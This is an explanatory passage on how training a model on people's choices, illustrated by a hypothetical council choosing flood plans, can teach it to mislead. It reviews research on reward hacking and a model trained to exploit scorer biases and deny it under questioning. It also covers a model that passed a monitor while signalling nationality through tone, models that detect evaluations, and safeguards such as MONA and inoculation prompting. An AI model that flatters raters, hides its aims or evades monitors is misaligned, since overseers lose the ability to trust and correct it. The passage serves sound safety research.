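Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms exploit ways of improving performance that their designers want them to ignore. In the cases they studied, a learner could make its own future task easier, as a news site might by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive present when a behaviour would improve performance, revealed when the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued when the learner does it.

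One of their tests is a guessing game with two random numbers, each centred on zero. The best guess for both is zero, but if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next turn and becomes trivial to predict. A learner that ignores the future guesses zero for both, while one that exploits this rule accepts a slightly worse score now for a better one later.

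The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's immediate reward by half a point and raises its reward on the next turn by a full point. Always cooperating averages 0 per turn, and always defecting averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner only on its immediate reward, so it should defect.

Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the size of each update. Learners trained this way often exploited the openings in the tests, especially in large populations with short intervals, even though the rule for updating each learner had not changed. Similarly, a developer who keeps the versions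 users like best and builds on them might favour a version whose plans make towns more trusting, although the training inside each version does not count next month's votes.

Even without selection among a population of learners, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action earns, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly compares cooperating after having cooperated with defecting after having defected. Its estimates can therefore rate cooperation as highly as defection, even if the method considers only the present turn.

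The learner trained in a population to play the prisoner's dilemma was a single number that set its probability of defecting. It couldn't represent its future, its opponent or its score, yet it came to act as if it were investing in later rewards. A model that exploits its councillors' mistakes may likewise have no representation of the councillors.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner received the benefits of its investment. Exploitation fell to near its original level in both tests, though one combination of a small population and short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

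The remedy failed in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article always increased readers' interest in its topic and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. When recommenders were compared at equal accuracy, it caused extra change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't find a way to exploit these effects. Since the researchers built the effects into the simulated readers, the experiment shows how an algorithm can amplify them, but not how large they are among real readers.

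### Telling a habit from an aim

Behaviour that exploits the chooser can't show on its own whether a proposer aims at being chosen or has picked up habits that win. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "strategic deception" for cases with evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and picks its answers on that basis. They treat habit and strategy as two ends of a scale, since a weak representation of a goal might influence an answer only partly. They regard most current sycophancy as probably habitual, but a model that understood its situation well enough could produce the same flattery to get good ratings.

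The most direct test is to give the model a chooser whose tastes differ from those of the choosers in its training. Carroll and colleagues suggest building on work by Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent roughly as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. An investigator could tell Brookhaven's model that the panel distrusts the word "proven" and votes for plans that exaggerate costs. The model should then exaggerate costs if it aims at approval, but keep overstating the tests if training left only a habit.

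Any good assistant adapts its style to its readers, so the investigator should ignore changes of tone and order. The prompt should also ask for accurate figures, because then the model has to choose between the panel's taste and the truth. Even a clear result wouldn't prove that Brookhaven's voters taught the model to aim at approval, since it might have behaved the same way before it was trained on votes. The investigator needs to test that earlier version too.

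Another test tells the model that nobody will choose, for example because the council will draw one of the ten plans by lot. A habit of overstating should persist under this prompt, but a model that overstates to win approval would no longer have a reason to. Brookhaven's model overstates one draft in a hundred, so 1,000 drafts under the usual prompt should include about ten overstated plans. If the new prompt cuts the rate to one in a thousand, another 1,000 drafts should include about one. However, the model might not believe the prompt, or might take it as a sign of a test. Shi and colleagues cite work in which advanced models changed their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation. The investigator would need many different wordings, including some unlike anything in training, to rule out a habit that depends on particular phrases.

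*The behavioral selection model* describes a further test, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it knows developers will train the behaviour away afterwards. A model that wants influence after training should refuse, to protect its reputation. An honest model would also refuse, so accepting is more informative than refusing.

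| Test | If the model has a habit | If it aims at approval | What can blur the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chooser with a new taste | It makes the old kind of claim | Its claims follow the new taste | Ordinary adaptation to an audience |
| A prompt stating that nobody will choose | Overstatement continues | Overstatement falls | Disbelief, or a habit tied to certain phrases |
| Reward for an openly bad answer | It may not respond to the offer | It accepts | A longer-term aim can make it refuse |
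| Changing its internal estimate of the chooser | Its claims stay the same | Its claims change | The change may disturb other things |

Researchers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before answering, but Williams and colleagues found that training on user feedback distorted this reasoning. Examining the network's internal representations avoids relying on this text. According to Shi and colleagues, a model with a misleading habit may still encode the correct answer internally, while a strategic one should also encode what the reader believes and the advantage of misleading them. But a model needs to represent its reader even to write for children or engineers, so the investigator should test whether this representation contributes to the false claim by changing it and seeing whether the claim changes.

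### A model built to please its scorer

Researchers have deliberately created a model with a known aim of this kind in order to study it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models while hiding that it did so, and four teams of people then investigated it. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the resulting model so that others could test their own methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

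They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as liking film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and reminders to vote. They then collected several answers to each of many prompts and scored each answer by how many applicable biases it exploited. They used DPO to train the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. Finally, they had Claude try to make the model confess, and trained the model to prefer answers that hid what it was doing.

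The researchers removed every example involving five of the biases from the DPO stage, yet DPO training made the model exploit those five more often too. The model had seen text describing these biases in reward models but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. A general tendency to supply whatever scores highly would explain this result more easily than a collection of separate habits would. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well to the five biases, which suggests that the training method affects how broadly the behaviour generalises.

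Before the concealment training, when asked why it had given odds as well as a percentage, the model cited biases in the reward models used to train it. After the training, it described the odds as a helpful way to express probabilities. Its confession rate fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret or could write the beginning of the model's answer.

Two indirect methods also stopped working. One had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other had it continue a third-person description of an assistant that behaved strangely. In Marks and colleagues' version, these had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts respectively. If Brookhaven's model had also been rewarded for concealment in training, its answer about whether it aims at approval would therefore be poor evidence.

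Sheshadri and colleagues had more success when they looked inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features that people can try to interpret. One feature was active when the model added a film recommendation, a needless decimal or a reminder to vote, and also when it processed the invented documents about biases. This suggests that one mechanism lies behind these behaviours. But in the original Llama model, the same feature is active mainly on text about chemistry and technology, and sometimes on text about machine learning. Its activity during the behaviours also doesn't show that it caused them, and the researchers were unsure whether finding it would have led an investigator to the hidden aim.

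The researchers planted this aim by teaching the model what its scorer liked and rewarding it for acting on that knowledge, then trained the model to keep quiet about it. Their experiment shows that a language model can learn a general tendency to please a scorer and hide it when questioned, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training on people's choices would produce that tendency. Methods that work on planted examples may also fail on accidental ones, as the detector in Wen and colleagues' experiment did.

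A fairer test of ordinary training would leave out the documents about biases and the lessons in concealment. Researchers could train a model on choices by people with many different tastes, then describe a new taste in the prompt and count how often the model misstates facts to suit it. Running the same test before training would show whether the choices taught the model to aim at approval. Running it on a model trained on choosers who all share one taste would show whether variety among choosers encourages this.

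## How can a designer use people's choices without teaching the proposer to mislead?

Most developers will have to decide what to do with the councils' votes before anyone knows whether their model aims at approval or has only picked up habits. Several safeguards could help in either case, though they have different drawbacks and some have much better evidence than others.

### Withholding the votes

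The most direct safeguard is to use votes only to select plans and to keep every record of them away from the model. Switching off training is not enough, because records of votes can reach the model through several kinds of text. The developer may collect the council's software logs for fine-tuning a year later, and the software may copy past decisions into prompts. A researcher may assemble a dataset of adopted plans without noticing that councillors chose them, much as JourneyDB collects the pictures that Midjourney's users enlarged. Councils also publish the plans they adopt but rarely the drafts they reject, so a future model pre-trained on web text will see mostly adopted plans.

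A developer can store votes where no training program reads them, but can't recall published plans. Even a few winning plans that leak into training data could do harm, despite being mixed with millions of other documents. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and code with hidden security flaws. Training on such code alone makes models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. After training on a mixture, the model gave such answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was flawed code. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the flawed examples, a model trained on only 20% flawed code gave malicious answers 22.3% of the time. Under such prompts, some misbehaviour remained even with 5% flawed code.

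This evidence is indirect, because flawed code is a cruder influence on a model than winning flood plans. It suggests that winning plans that leak into training might change a model mainly on requests similar to the ones they answered, and requests for flood plans are the ones that matter to Ashford.

Withholding votes from training also has a drawback, because votes carry information about real quality. If councillors catch overstatement more often than they fall for it, training on their votes makes it rarer. A developer who discards the votes loses that correction, along with what councillors know about cost, readability and their own town. Withholding all votes therefore makes most sense when the model already writes good plans and the councillors can't check the claims that matter most.

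### Choosing at random from the best few

Even when the votes are withheld from the proposer, selection can make a bad plan up to *n* times as common among the winners. Yu and colleagues' penalty on unusual answers can reduce this effect, as can not always picking the top-scoring proposal. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which ranks proposals from some base source by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. Sriraman and Block's shortlist works the same way, with *q* = 1/*M*.

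Taylor's result limits expected harm under any measure in which no plan has negative harm. As with the shortlist, no plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. Expected harm is the sum of each plan's harm times its probability, so it can be at most 1/*q* times the base source's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example that picking from the top 10% leads to at most ten times the base source's expected harm, and picking from the top 1% to at most a hundred times.

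Suppose, with invented figures, that adopting an overstated plan costs Ashford £20 million on average and other plans cost nothing extra. If one draft in a thousand is overstated, building a random draft has an expected cost of £20,000. With *q* = 0.1 the expected cost is at most £200,000, and with *q* = 0.01 it is at most £2 million. If the council always took the most reassuring of a very large number of drafts, the expected cost would approach the full £20 million.

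Best-of-10 has the same tenfold limit as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, but the quantilizer's pick ranks higher on average, at position 0.95 compared with 0.91. Councillors could apply this by shortlisting three plans out of thirty and drawing lots. They would then adopt an overstated plan about 1% of the time, compared with 3% if they took their favourite. But they might struggle to explain the lottery to residents.

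The difficulty is choosing *q*. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a misleading score. A model writes a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it usually tracks quality but ranks the rare bad answer highest. Applying quantilizers of different strengths to these numbers gives the following averages.

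| The pick comes from | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| Top 50% | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| Top 2% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

A designer who sees only the scores would keep lowering *q*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, objects to quantilizers on the grounds that each reduction in *q* seems to improve performance while it increases the risk, and that the failure may come suddenly.

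The guarantee also depends on the base source. If earlier training has already raised the model's rate of overstatement to 1%, the limit with *q* = 0.1 is 10%. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identified another condition, a ceiling on how much better a plan can be than its score suggests. Without that ceiling, the model's ordinary plans might turn out well on average only because a few superb plans with modest scores make up for some disasters with high ones. Picking from the top-scoring plans would then keep the disasters and drop the superb plans.

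Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games where the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car earned reward for being far to the right, so a system trained fully on the score parked on a hill instead of driving to the finish. Quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations beat the fully trained system in every game. But they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations in only one game and did somewhat worse in the other two. A council should check that a quantilizer beats taking the first draft before adopting it.

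Weak selection offers little protection if the model then trains on the winners, because the limits on how much each round can favor a plan multiply across rounds. If overstated plans always rank at the top and the model imitates its winners exactly, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 raises the share of overstated plans from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then 100% in three rounds. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

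### Letting better-informed people do the teaching

The councillors' votes could decide what the town builds while someone else's judgement trains the model. For example, an engineer with the test records could spend half an hour checking each of a few hundred drafts, and the developer could train the model only on the engineer's verdicts. The drafts should be a random sample from every batch, including rejected plans, because the winning plans would show only what the councillors liked.

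The evidence for this option is stronger than for most. Wen and colleagues' models misled people far less after training on actual correctness than after training on stand-ins for human approval, and accuracy rose when their critics gave the reward model the missing stories. Careful reviews are scarce, but by Aouad and colleagues' formula, a few hundred comparisons can deliver most of the improvement that hundreds of thousands could.

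A developer could also mix the two signals. Suppose the councillors prefer an overstated plan to a fair one 60% of the time, the engineer does so 5% of the time, and the engineer supplies a share *s* of the training comparisons. The overstated plan then wins with probability

0.6(1 − *s*) + 0.05*s*,

which falls below one half when *s* exceeds about 18%. Beyond that share, training makes overstatement rarer.

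This calculation fails if the model can tell who will judge a draft, for the same reason that careful towns stop protecting trusting ones once requests identify the town. The engineer's sample should therefore come from ordinary requests that give no sign an engineer will read the result.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples with the kind of evaluation they received, in the hope that the model will learn how answers change as review gets stronger and extend the pattern to review stronger than any in its training. The paper reports two deliberately small experiments as initial evidence. The labels could also teach a model what weak review lets through, so a developer who used them would need to test the model both with and without the labels.

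### Rewarding each step on an overseer's forecast

Some misleading strategies take several steps. Suppose the model first drafts the checklist that councillors will use to compare plans, and writes the plans a week later. Reinforcement learning over the whole job would credit the checklist with the votes that followed, so the model could learn to leave the test records off the checklist. Such a checklist might look harmless to anyone who read it.

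Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove that incentive. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step *i* to maximise

*r*_*i* + (expected total of later rewards).

MONA replaces the second part with approval, which is an overseer's estimate, made at the time, of how useful the step will be:

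*r*_*i* + *a*_*i*.

The reward for the checklist then depends only on the overseer's judgment of the checklist itself, not on later votes. The model can still learn steps that help in the long run, as long as the overseer can see why they would.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, so its measured reward rose while its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. Under MONA it earned less reward and wrote better code. The setting is artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve.

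In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision, while cash flow indicated it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model passed the monitor but conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationality on the application, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance hardly changed, and it reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

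In the third setting, a grid, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole but could score twice by obstructing a camera. Agents that optimised over longer horizons learned to do this, but agents trained with MONA did not.

The result depends on the overseer forecasting without seeing outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the loan decision-maker would do next, the model learned to influence that copy through its tone, and the hidden signal came back. Liang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that raters should judge advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences, which might stop people rewarding flattery that later hurts them. Farquhar and colleagues worry that such hindsight makes multi-step tricks possible again. They see a similar danger in delegating approval to a prediction market, where traders might notice the hidden nationality,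 correctly predict a high score and never mention that anything was wrong. Traders betting on whether Ashford's council will adopt a plan could likewise price in the plan's persuasiveness.

MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as sycophancy, an example Farquhar and colleagues give. In Everitt's terms, it removes the model's incentive to control later rewards but not its incentive to control the present approval. When a council votes on a plan nobody has built, its vote is already an overseer's forecast, so using that vote as the approval would reward a single overstated plan exactly as before. MONA would help Ashford only against strategies that prepare the councillors over several meetings.

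MONA also rules out good ideas that the overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and think developers should improve their monitoring first.

### Asking for the fault during training

Developers who have only the councillors' votes can still change what a model learns from them. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour. For flood plans, the developer would train on the winning plans but begin each request with a line telling the model to describe the tests more favourably than the records justify. Councils would then use the model without that line.

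It may work because training adjusts the weights to make each winning plan more probable. If the instruction already makes an overstated plan likely, the weights need little adjustment, so training is less likely to make the model overstate in general. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest roughly this explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers in Spanish and capital letters, with a line in the training prompts saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the line, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals.

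Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried a case closer to the council's. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on conversations where the user's solution to an arithmetic problem was always right and the model praised it, which taught it to agree with wrong solutions too. Telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced this effect, usually with a small loss of skill at the original task. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" worked badly.

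In another test, the researchers trained a model only on programs that cheated to pass a visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems without cheating than it had before training. The instructions that best brought out the fault before training usually worked best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90, so developers can screen candidate instructions before training with them. However, an instruction works poorly if the model refuses to follow it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often failed to bring out the fault, so its method puts the fault in a separate add-on set of weights instead.

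The method also requires the developer to know the fault in advance, which would have been possible for overstated tests but hard for Composer's clarifying questions. Wichers and colleagues saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of their six models became more willing to misbehave on request. They tested only fine-tuning on examples, and the results for reinforcement learning conflict. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly every time with the instruction and almost never without it, while *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues that found only partial protection. Anthropic has used the method in training its production models, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

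Prompts can also bring back bad behaviour after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the training instruction could do this even when they had the opposite meaning. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the behaviour was more common when a prompt put the model in an internal state resembling the one in training, though this was a correlation in one family of models. Special marker words don't reliably prevent this either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model misbehaved when ordinary English hinted at the marker. A councillor might well ask for "a strong case for the barrier", which is close to what a developer would have written to inoculate the model.

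Inoculation can also suppress things the developer wanted to teach. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) addresses this by training on a checked set of good examples under ordinary prompts and using the inoculating prompt only for the rest. For Ashford, the checked set could be the plans the engineer reviewed.

### Comparing the model with its untrained copy

Any method of training on votes can fail unnoticed, so the developer should keep a copy of the proposer from before that training and compare the two regularly. The comparison should include requests like the councils' own, as well as cases with known answers, such as finished flood projects whose test records engineers have already examined. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous and involved fish. The model answered ordinary questions safely and scored as well as before on a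 standard test of truthfulness. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were malicious, compared with none for a road trip.

Suppose a developer trains a model on councillors' choices for ten rounds and then runs such a check. The numbers here are invented. Both models write 50 plans for each of 40 finished projects, and an engineer marks the plans that overstate the tests. Councillors then compare 200 pairs of plans from each model, and the engineer records how often they pick the worse plan.

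| Measure | Original copy | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that overstate the tests | 2 of 2,000 | 12 of 2,000 |
| Pairs in which councillors picked the worse plan | 60 of 200 | 82 of 200 |
| Wins when councillors compare the two models | 42% | 58% |

The councillors now make mistakes in 41% of pairs, up from 30%, though the last row alone would look like progress. Chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in fifty. If the trained model were winning because its plans were better, the councillors would have no reason to misjudge them more often. Wen and colleagues also found that approval and error rose together.

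If the developer had checked after only five rounds and found 5 overstated plans against 2, that would have been weak evidence of a difference, because two identical models would give a split at least that uneven in the same direction about 23% of the time. Larger samples take more of the engineer's time, although a model with access to the test records could do the first pass.

The copy also lets the developer separate the effect of training from the effect of choosing, which neither El and Zou's experiment nor Cursor's did. Suppose councillors are 1.5 times as likely to pick an overstated plan as a fair one. If they choose among ten drafts from the copy, overstated plans rise from 0.1% of drafts to 0.14% of winners. Training raises the share to 0.6% of drafts, and choosing then raises it to about 0.9% of winners. The copy may have its own habits from earlier choosers, so comparing against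 it shows only what the new votes added. Checking plans against the test records shows how often they overstate in absolute terms.

The developer could go back to the original copy and retrain it with the engineer making a quarter of the comparisons. If the engineer had a 5% error rate, overstatement would fall to about 0.05% after ten rounds, by the formula. With 2,000 comparisons per round and half an hour per review, the engineer would spend 250 hours on each round. Most of that time would be wasted if the pairs were random, because only about four in 2,000 would contain an overstated plan, and the engineer would see one of them. The developer could save time by writing overstated versions of fair plans and having the engineer check those pairs, as long as the developer still compares the retrained copy with the original on plans that weren't written for this purpose.
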